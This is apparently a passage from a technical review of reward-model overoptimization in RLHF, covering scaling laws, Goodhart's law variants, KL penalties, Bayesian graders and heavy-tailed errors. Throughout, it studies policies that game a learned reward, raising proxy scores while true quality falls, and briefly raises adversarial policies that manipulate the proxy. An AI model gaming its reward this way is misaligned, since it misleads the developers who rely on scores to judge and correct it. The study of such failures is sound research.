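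Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found the same pattern in creative writing. They trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters on the votes that stories received on Reddit, then used it to train smaller judges. They trained policies with DPO on the smaller judges' choices between pairs of new stories, and rated the policies on an Elo scale. When the policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters and the judge wrote out its reasoning before its verdict, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460.

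Raychev and colleagues found that judges that gave a verdict without reasoning were less accurate on a fixed test set than judges that reasoned. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained against the non-reasoning judges reached a higher peak in true quality. This counts against a guess by Gao and colleagues, based on weak evidence, that two reward models with equal loss on test data would hold up equally well under optimization. Raychev and colleagues caution that the two kinds of judge also differed in how they learned, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference.

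### Do stronger policies overoptimize more?

Gao and colleagues compared policies of two sizes and found no sign that the larger one was better at exploiting flaws in the proxy, as would be expected if training works like an attacker. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. This held for both a tiny proxy and a large one. However, two sizes are very few, and the researchers asked for a closer look.

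Later experiments do not show larger policies doing worse either. In the DPO experiments, the smallest model deteriorated most, and did so almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

The runs by Yang and colleagues without their countermeasure show no clear trend. The table gives each policy's best gold score and its average over steps 400 to 600, in percent:

| Policy size | Medical: best | Medical: late | Science: best | Science: late |
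|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |

The policy in the middle lost the most on both benchmarks, and the largest still had the best late scores.

These policies are all far weaker than the strongest models of 2026. Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to capture adversarial Goodhart, in which the policy actively manipulates the proxy, because their models were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies". They wrote that the laws may break down once models can do this, and advised caution in extrapolating. A policy that deliberately looks for exploits could jump straight to one, which these smooth curves would not predict.

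### Whether training finds the errors, and whether they win

The curves partly support the second premise, that optimization finds the errors. In most of the experiments, the policy's proxy reward eventually rose while its gold reward fell, so the policy must have been moving towards outputs that the proxy overrates. But a worst-case search would go directly to the outputs that the proxy overrates most, and gold reward would not be expected to rise first, as it did. Training evidently improves real quality as long as that is an easy way to raise the score.

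Not every flawed proxy causes true quality to fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score is wrong about every output but still ranks them all correctly, so choosing the best of n by that proxy does no harm.

However, a smooth average can hide abrupt failures on individual prompts. Gao and colleagues show the answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the selected answer was "A sponge". At n = 100, it was an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a far higher proxy reward and a much lower gold reward. The gold reward for this riddle rose, fell and rose again as n grew, and the smooth curve appeared only in the average over many prompts.

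Rare exploits also barely change the average. If one answer in a thousand scores five standard deviations lower than it otherwise would, the average drops by only 0.005 standard deviations. A rare but dangerous exploit could therefore appear during the rise without being visible in the curve.

The third premise, that errors come to outweigh real quality, depends on when training stops. After the peak, each further step lowers true quality, but the total gain disappears only much later, if the laws hold that far. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats such curves as support for the stronger claim that reward hacking is a "structural instability" of alignment by proxy. That is a fair description of endless training against a fixed proxy, but not of training that stops near the peak, where the policy is better than it was at the start.

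To stop training at the peak, the developer needs an independent measure of quality, and good measures are expensive. Because the peak is broad, occasional checks may be enough. Yang and colleagues checked every 20 steps, and the steepest decline they saw took about 400 steps.

### What a learned gold reward cannot show

Most of these experiments use a neural network to measure true quality, and that network also makes mistakes. In the riddle example, an answer selected at n = 30,000 describes a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model gave this answer 0.55, so the gold curve shows it as an improvement over "A sponge", which scored 0.48.

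The gold model's mistakes could distort the results in either direction. Gao and colleagues raise the possibility that a gold model and a proxy built from similar networks may make the same mistakes. A policy that exploits these shared mistakes would raise both curves, so the experiment would understate the damage. The gold model may also score strange outputs late in optimization too low when people would find them acceptable, in which case the experiment would exaggerate the fall in quality. The gold judge used by Raychev and colleagues agreed with Reddit's votes on 79 percent of held-out story pairs. They stress that this does not establish how well it judges stories written by a heavily optimized policy, and a limited check with a different learned judge was inconclusive.

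The human-judged curve from 2020 shows the same rise and fall, so the use of a learned gold reward probably did not create the pattern. But the curve covers one simple task, in which a reader can check a short summary against a short post. Where people cannot easily check an answer, their approval may keep rising along with the proxy score, as it did for the robot hand that only appeared to grasp the ball.

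A gold score also doesn't measure how much harm a bad output does. Two answers can score two standard deviations below average, one because it rambles and the other because it recommends a dangerous dose of a drug.

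## Why selecting on an imperfect score can help, stall or harm

In the measured curves, gold reward usually rises and then falls, but the curves alone don't show why. Simple models of the score's errors can reproduce each part of that pattern. In all of these models, the optimizer selects only for a high score, not for errors, so a fall in quality is not by itself evidence of a worst-case search.

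### Independent noise

Suppose an answer's proxy reward is its true quality plus random noise that is unrelated to quality. This is the simplest form of regressional Goodhart, and Gao and colleagues work it out. If quality and noise both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero, answers with a given score have

average quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)),

where Var is the variance. When the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. An answer that scores 4 is then worth 2 on average, and half of every gain in score is real. The table shows what best-of-n achieves when quality and noise each have a standard deviation of one:

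| n | Average score of the chosen answer | Its average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The gap between the chosen answer's score and its quality keeps growing, as the optimizer's curse predicts, but its quality never declines. More noise slows the gain in quality without reversing it. If the noise has three times the standard deviation of quality, only a tenth of each gain in score is a gain in quality, yet the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers is still about one standard deviation better than a typical one. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, credits Scott Garrabrant with the related observation that when two quantities are jointly normal and positively correlated, picking the highest value of one is still the best way to get a high value of the other.

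This does not hold for every kind of noise. With heavy-tailed noise, in which huge errors are much more common than under a normal distribution, the gain in quality can shrink to nothing. The noise may also be larger for some options than for others. Arbital describes an agent with ten possible actions. Five are worth 10 each, and the agent estimates their value with a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and the agent estimates their value with a standard deviation of 100. Every estimate is right on average, but about 90 percent of the time the highest one belongs to a bad action. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate therefore gets about −17 on average, while one that chooses at random gets −5. A reward model may well have a similar problem when it scores a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar answers.

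Gao and colleagues use the noise model to interpret their fitted laws. They attribute the early gap between proxy and gold reward to noise. Noise of this kind cannot make gold reward fall, so they expect extremal Goodhart to cause the fall and to account for most of the coefficient β. If larger reward models are more reliable on unfamiliar outputs, this would also explain why β shrank as they made the reward model larger.

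### Features that stop tracking quality

Suppose answers improve with length up to 300 words and get worse after that, but annotators compared only answers of up to 250 words. A reward model that has learned that longer is better will rank every pair as the annotators did. Training against it improves the answers until they reach 300 words, then makes them steadily worse. More comparisons from the same source would not reveal the problem. Gao and colleagues report something similar in other experiments, where optimized policies wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

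*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that if a reward model's expected error on test data is low enough, worst-case regret is guaranteed to be low. Regret is how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible one. But a reward model can have a low error on its data and still produce a policy with large regret, mainly because training the policy changes which outputs the reward model has to score.

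### Valued features that the score leaves out

A score can also be right about everything it measures but leave out something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes. More of each is better, but they compete for limited resources, and the proxy includes only some of them.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four values cannot add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers choose to reward only revenue and engagement. The table traces one possible path, assuming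 that no attribute can fall below zero:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the proxy helps at first because the system started with too little revenue and engagement. Past the middle, the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh each further gain in revenue and engagement.

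Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimization converges to some state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. Otherwise the optimizer could raise the proxy by taking a little more from an omitted attribute and giving it to a rewarded one. The harm depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. In the table they stop at zero, so the loss is modest. They also prove that if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, and gains in some attributes cannot compensate indefinitely for losses in others, optimization eventually pushes true utility below any given level.

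The model assumes that the optimizer reaches the proxy's maximum and that the attributes compete. A chatbot can usually make an answer more polite without making it less accurate, so politeness need not fall to its minimum when the score leaves it out. The model fits better when the answer has a length limit and each sentence of flattery takes the place of a sentence of substance. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the human can end up better off by changing the proxy at regular intervals.

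### When a rise turns into a fall

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* contains an example small enough to calculate exactly. A model has five possible outputs:

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The proxy scores the three common outputs almost correctly but scores the two rare ones far too high. The next table shows how the policy that maximizes proxy reward under a KL penalty changes with the strength of optimization, λ. We define λ as one divided by the penalty coefficient, so a weaker penalty means a larger λ.

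| λ | Proxy reward | True reward | Share of c | Share of d and e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 16% | 4% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 35% | 11% |
| 6 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 55% | 31% |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 50% | 48% |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 20% | 80% |

True reward climbs from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then drops to 0.40. Best-of-n gives a similar curve, which peaks at 0.68 when n is 8. By n = 100 it has dropped to 0.29, which is worse than no selection, and it approaches 0.10 as output e is selected more and more often.

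As λ increases, average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true reward and proxy reward among the outputs the policy currently produces. True reward therefore rises only while outputs with higher proxy reward tend to be better. At the start, almost all outputs are a, b or c, which the proxy ranks correctly. By λ = 6, the policy hardly ever produces a and mostly produces c, d and e, which the proxy ranks in reverse order. The proxy's errors were there from the start, but they made little difference while the policy still produced many bad outputs that selection could make rarer.

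The same rule explains why quality keeps rising however hard one selects when the noise is independent and normal. In that case, the covariance always equals the variance of quality.

A second proxy in the same paper overrates a common output instead of a rare one. It gives a reward of 0.90 to the worthless output *a*, which the policy already produces half the time. Finding this error takes no search, so true reward falls from the start. Khalaf and colleagues, whom the paper cites, identify four possible curves for methods that select among samples: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement.

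### How often quality falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often true reward falls as a proxy is optimized in small simulated environments, such as grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. In each environment they drew two reward functions at random, used one as the true reward, and mixed the two to make proxies that ranged from close to the true reward to far from it. They then optimized each proxy with increasing strength. True reward peaked and then fell in 19.3 percent of the 30,400 data points.

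That figure counts even tiny falls, and it would be different if the team had drawn its proxies differently. It doesn't estimate how often RLHF goes wrong, because the rewards were random rather than learned from comparisons and the experiments involved no language models. But the experiments do show that optimizing a wrong proxy as far as possible often causes no fall.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the difference with the geometry that Skalse and colleagues used, in which each reward function points in one direction through the space of possible policies, a shape with flat sides. A walker in such a space might want to go north but follow a compass that points 30 degrees north of east. Each step takes the walker partly north until a fence running from north-west to south-east blocks the path. The walker can then get further in the compass direction only by following the fence south-east,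 which loses ground to the north. If the compass had pointed 60 degrees north of east, the walker would have followed the fence north-west and kept moving north.

Away from the boundary, optimizing any proxy less than 90 degrees off the true reward increases the true reward. The true reward can start to fall when the policy reaches a side of the shape, where it has stopped taking some action altogether and cannot reduce it further. Each new side changes the policy's direction again and brings another risk of a fall. The risk is smaller when the proxy points in nearly the same direction as the true reward.

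This leads to a stopping rule. As optimization continues, each unit of movement gains less proxy reward. A developer who knows the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward can stop when that gain drops below a threshold that depends on the angle. The rule prevented every fall in true reward in the experiments, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it has to stop before any true reward within the allowed angle could fall, even though most of them would have kept rising.

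A small error can also do a lot of damage if the policy can collect it repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* gives an example in which a faulty proxy values an intermediate state at only a twentieth of the final prize. After taking the prize, the agent has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state, so it gets a higher average proxy reward by staying in the intermediate state forever.

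### How much improvement the data can support

More comparisons should make a proxy safer to optimize, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives a limit on how much they can help. In its model, every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. The developer has M comparisons and may move the policy by at most K nats of KL divergence. However the developer uses the data, the average gain in true quality satisfies

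gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Roughly, the achievable gain grows like √min(log M, K), and whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit.

Moving a distribution by K nats of KL divergence can raise the average of a normally distributed quantity by at most σ√(2K), where σ is the quantity's standard deviation before the move. This limit applies here because the starting policy chooses answers independently of their quality, so the quality of its answers is normally distributed around the mean.

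M limits the possible gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing an answer outside the data gains nothing on average. A developer can at most find the best of the 2pM, and the best of N normal draws is on average at most about σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

With a KL budget of 6 nats, roughly that of best-of-n at n = 1,000, the gain cannot exceed 3.5σ. About 200 relevant comparisons are enough to make the KL budget the tighter limit. Doubling the limit on gain requires both four times the KL divergence and raising the number of relevant compared answers to the fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million.

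The paper also constructs a dataset and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the limit, even when the labels are noisy. It recommends setting K in proportion to log(pM), because a smaller K misses some of the available improvement and a larger K risks overoptimization.

The paper's experiments use proxies of three sizes and mainly test how peak gold reward depends on M. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, √log M explains 99.2 percent of the variation, log M 99.0 percent, √M 80 percent and M itself 57 percent. These results clearly rule out rapid growth but barely separate √log M from log M. As M goes from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, log M only rises from 6.4 to 12.6, and over that range √log M is almost a linear function of log M. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, statistical tests do favour √log M.

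A bigger gap lies between the experiment and the proof. In the proof, comparisons help only in choosing among the answers they cover, but the experiment used only new test prompts, so the whole gain came from the proxy's ability to generalize. The theory represents that ability only through the fraction p. The good fit therefore supports the formula more than it supports the explanation. The researchers leave tests with human preferences and with policy training to future work.

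### A grader that selection cannot fool

The formula describes a gain that levels off, not one that reverses. One step in the proof shows what kind of grader would behave this way. Let the grader score each answer by its posterior mean, which is the answer's expected quality given all the comparison data and a correct prior. The prior is a statement of how likely each possible quality was before anyone saw the data. For any policy that chooses answers using only those data,

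average true quality of the chosen answers = average score of the chosen answers.

This is because, once we know the data, the policy's choice of an answer gives us no further information about that answer's quality. An answer that scores 3 has an average true quality of 3, whether the policy picked it at random or searched through a million answers to find it. If training raises the average score by one point, average true quality also rises by one point, so overoptimization cannot occur.

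In the first example of this section, with equal variances, the posterior mean is half the raw score. Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so best-of-n would choose the same answers, and the only benefit is that the scores would no longer be too high. The correction matters more when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Answer A scores 2 with a noise variance of 1, and answer B scores 4 with a noise variance of 9. Their posterior means are 1 and 0.4, so the corrected scores rank A above B, while the raw scores rank B above A. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian adjustment works the same way.

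The equality holds only on average, so the grader may be badly wrong about particular answers. It also requires that the policy's choices reflect no knowledge of quality beyond the comparison data, since someone who knew the true qualities could pick out the answers that the grader overrates. Ordinary reward models are usually trained to find a single best fit to the comparisons rather than a posterior mean, with no allowance for how little evidence there may be about a particular answer.

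The main objection is that nobody has the correct prior. Arbital argues that the Bayesian remedy assumes a perfect prior and perfect estimates of variance. If either has a large flaw, a search over a very wide range of options would probably find and magnify it. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* adds that averaging many imperfect guesses about what people value only produces another imperfect guess. The average may withstand more optimization, but this is a difference of degree.

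That essay also considers a weaker requirement, calibration, which means that no systematic correction of the estimates, up or down, would improve them. Developers can check calibration against experience, but they have the least experience with extreme scores, which are the ones optimization produces. The *AISC team report*, from a 2023 research project on limiting optimization, says that maximizing expected value is always optimal with well-calibrated beliefs, but that in some situations a wrong prior can make a large difference to the true value achieved.

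A grader that scores almost every answer correctly can still fail under strong selection. In a variant of the equal-variance example, the grader correctly halves the raw score for 999 answers in 1,000. For the remaining answer, the noise has a standard deviation of 5 instead of 1, so the grader should divide the score by 26, but it still only halves it. A random sample of 100 answers would usually contain none of these misjudged answers. Under best-of-n, the true quality of the chosen answers reaches about 2.0 at n = 1,000 but drops to about 0.9 at n = 10,000, where the grader's score for them averages about 4. A sample of 10,000 contains around ten misjudged answers, and one of them gets the highest score about three times in four.

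## What a penalty on distance from the starting model restricts

A reward model that scores nearly every answer correctly can still mislead training if the search reaches the few answers it scores wrongly. Developers have mostly relied on the KL penalty to keep training away from those answers. The formula for the best policy under this penalty gives the extra reward an exploit needs before training favors it.

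### The price of an unlikely output

With the penalty, the policy maximizes expected score − β × KL. Write r(y) for the score of output y and ρ for the reference policy, and define a new distribution

π\*(y) = ρ(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/ρ(y)) + β log Z. If we put this in place of the score in the objective, the terms in ρ cancel:

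expected score − β × KL(π, ρ) = β log Z − β × KL(π, π\*).

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. Lambert calls it the reward-tilted reference.

For any two outputs a and b, Z drops out:

π\*(a) / π\*(b) = ρ(a) / ρ(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β).

An output that is k nats less likely than another under the reference policy therefore needs β × k more reward to become equally likely. Suppose an exploit is 50 nats less likely than an ordinary answer, a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. If β is 0.1, the exploit needs 5 more units of reward. A reward model that gives it 5 more units predicts that annotators would prefer it 99.3 percent of the time. If β is 0.01, the exploit needs only half a unit more, which corresponds to a predicted preference rate of 62 percent.

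A language model gives every text some probability, so the penalty never rules an exploit out. The penalty is also small for exploits that the reference policy already produces. If 5 percent of the reference policy's answers flatter the user, flattery is 2.9 nats less likely than everything else, and at β = 0.1 it needs only 0.29 units of extra reward to make up half the answers. *ARMOR* (2026) likewise points out that a model can collapse onto a few shortcuts with little penalty if they exist in the reference distribution. The penalty for shifting toward a kind of output depends on the total probability of that kind, so a million variants of an exploit that are each 50 nats less likely than everything else are together only about 36 nats less likely.

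Under the penalty, two outputs with the same score keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy. If a grader accepts both correct answers and fakes, the penalty pulls the share of fakes among accepted answers back to its original level. This can lower accuracy. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training pushed the share of fakes below that level, but a penalty weight (β) of 0.3 brought it back up and lowered accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent.

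### The Bayesian reading

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π\* is the posterior. Training with the penalty then amounts to finding the policy closest to that posterior, a standard technique called variational inference.

Without the penalty, the best policy gives the highest-scoring output every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward were perfect. If the reward model is flawed, that output may well be the one whose score is most wrong.

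The Bayesian reading explains why penalized models stay fluent and varied, but it does not make the score more trustworthy. If the reward model overrates an answer by one unit, the update at β = 0.1 multiplies that answer's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, just as it would if the answer deserved the higher score. The Bayesian grader in the previous section avoids this by discounting scores that rest on little evidence, but the prior here describes only how likely each text is, not how good it is. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that policies can exploit a reward model's errors and that their account takes the reward model as given.

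### Does the penalty improve quality?

The penalty might help simply by stopping the policy from moving too far from the starting model. It might also lead the policy to better outputs at the same distance, which would be a stronger reason to use it. Gao and colleagues tested this by training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, using penalties of different strengths.

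In these runs, gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the starting model, so the penalty acted like early stopping. At a given KL divergence, penalized policies had higher proxy reward but no measurable gain in gold reward, so the additional proxy reward was all error. The higher proxy reward is expected from the formula, since π\* earns more proxy reward than any other policy at the same distance.

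Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before a run. PPO's limit on each update also slows the growth of KL divergence, even without a KL penalty (β = 0). This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, but the researchers do not know why.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) got a similar result more recently in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy against a judge that gives scores without reasoning first, using penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. When a stronger gold judge evaluated the policies, every weight led to much the same reward hacking as training without a penalty.

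Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report a large benefit from the penalty. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, with a small language model as the judge. Accuracy started at 37.5 percent and ended at 1.9 percent without a penalty and 55.5 percent with one. This does not contradict Gao and colleagues, because it compares models at the end of training rather than at equal distance from the starting model. In similar runs with a smaller policy, accuracy without a penalty peaked early and then fell, so stopping early might have captured much of the benefit. When a rule checked the answers instead of a judge, the penalty lowered the smaller policy's accuracy from 52.1 to 44.2 percent.

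Another result from Ackermann and colleagues suggests that distance is not all that matters. On the Reddit summarization task, they periodically replaced the reference policy with the current one. Each replacement multiplies in another factor of exp(r/β), so in theory i rounds lead to the same optimum as a single round with the penalty β/i. In practice, no fixed penalty reached as high a gold score as replacement did. A policy with 1 billion parameters beat the dataset's summaries 78.1 percent of the time with replacement and 62.2 percent without it, as judged by the gold reward model.

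Ackermann and colleagues think that long training between replacements moves the policy into flat regions, where small changes to its weights barely affect the score, and they found that the reward model was more accurate there. When they penalized large gradients directly and dropped the KL penalty, accuracy in the judge experiment rose to 67.8 percent. Apparently the path a policy takes during training matters as well as its distance from the starting model, and a KL penalty controls that path only indirectly.

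### Huge errors that cost almost no divergence

KL divergence is an average over outputs, so a policy can do something extreme very rarely without moving far from the starting model. Whether this raises its average reward much depends on how quickly the reward model's errors become rarer as they get larger. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove several results about this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*.

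A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, meaning that e^(sx) × P(X > x) goes to infinity for every positive s. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

Suppose the proxy reward of the reference policy's outputs is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any target reward, however high, and any KL budget above zero, however small, some policy exceeds the target within the budget. To construct one, pick a high threshold t and raise the probability of rewards above t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward, and it costs roughly

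(c/t) × log((c/t) / P(X > t)) nats.

The table shows this calculation for c = 10 and three kinds of tail: a power law with P(X > t) = 1/t³, an exponential with P(X > t) = e^(−t), and a standard normal.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL, power law | KL, exponential | KL, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 10.0 | 50,000 |
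| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 5,000,000 |

In every row, average reward rises by about 10 or more. As errors get larger and rarer, the penalty for exploiting them approaches zero under the power law but becomes prohibitively large under the normal distribution.

The result also applies to language models, because a policy that writes one token at a time can reproduce any such reweighting of whole texts. If true quality is light-tailed, a tiny KL divergence can hardly change its average, so the proxy reward can rise sharply while true quality stays about the same. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, but "catastrophic" here means only that the average answer is no better than before training. The theorem does not address how much harm the rare exploits do.

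A model with a limited context can write only finitely many texts, so its rewards have a maximum and cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. In practice, it matters whether errors behave like a heavy tail over the range that training can reach. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models looked light-tailed.

### Light-tailed, independent errors

The result is much better if error is independent of quality and both are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues show that the true quality of the best policy then rises without limit as β shrinks towards zero, provided that quality has no upper limit.

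The tilting formula shows why. If the score is quality plus error, then

exp(score/β) = exp(quality/β) × exp(error/β).

When error is independent of quality, the second factor favours good and bad answers equally. As long as Z is finite, the policy ends up with the same quality it would have had under a perfect score at the same β. The errors only add to its divergence from the starting model, which doubles if quality and error follow the same normal distribution.

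Kwa and colleagues find the same contrast without KL divergence, in a model that picks a random answer from those scoring above a threshold and then keeps raising the threshold. Best-of-n with a large n works in a similar way. They assume that error is independent of quality. If the tail of the error is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the average quality of the chosen answers falls back to the reference policy's average, because an extreme score almost always comes from one huge error on an ordinary answer. If the tail of the error is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit. Both results need slightly stronger conditions on the tails than the KL results do. Replacing the KL penalty with a score threshold would therefore not remove the problem.

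### Why independence probably fails

The weakest assumption behind the hopeful result is that a reward model's errors are independent of answer quality. The errors would have to be equally large on excellent, mediocre and terrible answers.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors look harmless because they are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Quality follows a standard normal distribution. Answers with a quality between −1 and 1 get normally distributed noise with a variance of 4, and the scores of all other answers are exactly right. But a score above 6 is around a million times more likely to come from an ordinary answer with a large positive error than from an answer that is really that good. As the score threshold rises, average quality approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because selection still favours the best answers within the noisy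 range. They are still right that average quality stays low however hard one selects.

They think gold reward fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues most likely because error and quality depend on each other. For instance, features that wrongly raise a reward model's score may also make an answer worse, as padding would. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a stronger search might find heavy tails in the open models.

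Kwa and colleagues' theorems describe which policies the penalty permits, but training may never reach those policies. They think training is more likely to make both reward and KL divergence large than to settle on a policy with almost no divergence. They are more worried about setups that hold KL divergence near a fixed target, as the first work on RLHF for language models did by adjusting β during the run. In such setups, an exploit can become more severe without using more of the KL budget, while further improvements in quality must draw on the same budget as the exploit.

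In the power-law table, the reference policy exceeds the three thresholds t once in a billion samples, once in a trillion and once in 10¹⁸. A training run will probably never sample such outputs unless earlier updates have made them more common. Sampling is least likely to find the exploits that use the least KL divergence.

### Penalizing the states a policy visits

An agent's actions change the situation it faces next, unlike a chatbot's answer, which ends the episode. *Correlated Proxies* shows that small changes in an agent's actions can therefore add up. In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

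The paper therefore penalizes changes in the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. It also replaces KL divergence with χ² divergence, the average of π/ρ − 1 over the policy's own behaviour. KL divergence grows with the logarithm of π/ρ, so χ² penalizes previously very rare behaviour far more heavily. The three power-law policies in the table have very small KL divergences but χ² divergences of about 100,000, one million and 100 million.

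With this measure, the paper proves a lower bound on the improvement in true reward over the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/c) × (proxy gain − √((1 − c²) × χ²)).

Here c is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and both gains are in standard deviations. If c is 0.8, χ² is 1 and the proxy gain is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the proxy gain is 0.5 instead, the bound is slightly negative, so it guarantees no improvement. The paper also proves that almost any penalty on actions alone fails to give such a guarantee in general.

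The experiments compared the best setting of each penalty. The table shows median true reward, where higher is better:

| Training | Glucose (thousands) | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.26 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 | −29.57 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −73.4 | −1.33 | −12.20 | 16.81 |
| χ² on states and actions | −47.6 | −1.15 | −11.17 | 16.94 |

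Both penalties prevented the collapse, but in the glucose and pandemic simulators, the KL penalty on actions did so only by keeping the policy about as good as it was at the start. The last row, for RLHF, shows χ² on actions, which has only a small advantage over KL. It shows actions because penalizing actions and penalizing occupancy are equivalent when the model writes a single answer. According to the paper, the two should give different results for language-model agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

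### Training without the penalty

Many developers now train reasoning models without the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues give GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, although the Kimi team kept the penalty in 2025 for stability. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and collaborators found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered reward, so they set its weight, β, to zero. Lambert reports that with long chains of tool calls, the pressing problem is a growing mismatch between the copy of the model that writes the outputs and the copy that training updates. Newer methods limit that mismatch instead of the distance from the starting model.

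Most of these recipes use rewards that a program checks, which Lambert considers much less prone to overoptimization, so they are weak evidence that a learned reward is safe without a penalty. But Liu and colleagues also left the penalty out by default when training against learned judges, because it did not improve results.

A policy trained without the penalty does not necessarily move far from the starting model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with a reward for success and no KL penalty. They trained other models to imitate fixed examples of the same tasks. The reinforcement learning models moved less far for the same gain, and their scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed, while the models trained by imitation lost much more of their earlier ability.

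Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to training on the policy's own outputs. Each update reweights answers that the policy already gives, so when a task has many solutions, training tends towards those closest to the starting model. They prove this for a simplified setting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the smaller loss of earlier abilities to training on the policy's own outputs rather than to choices such as a KL penalty.

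This tendency applies to a choice among equally good solutions. Once a model solves a task, moving further from the starting model doesn't increase a success reward. With a learned reward model, a stranger output may always score slightly higher, and KL divergence kept growing in Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty.

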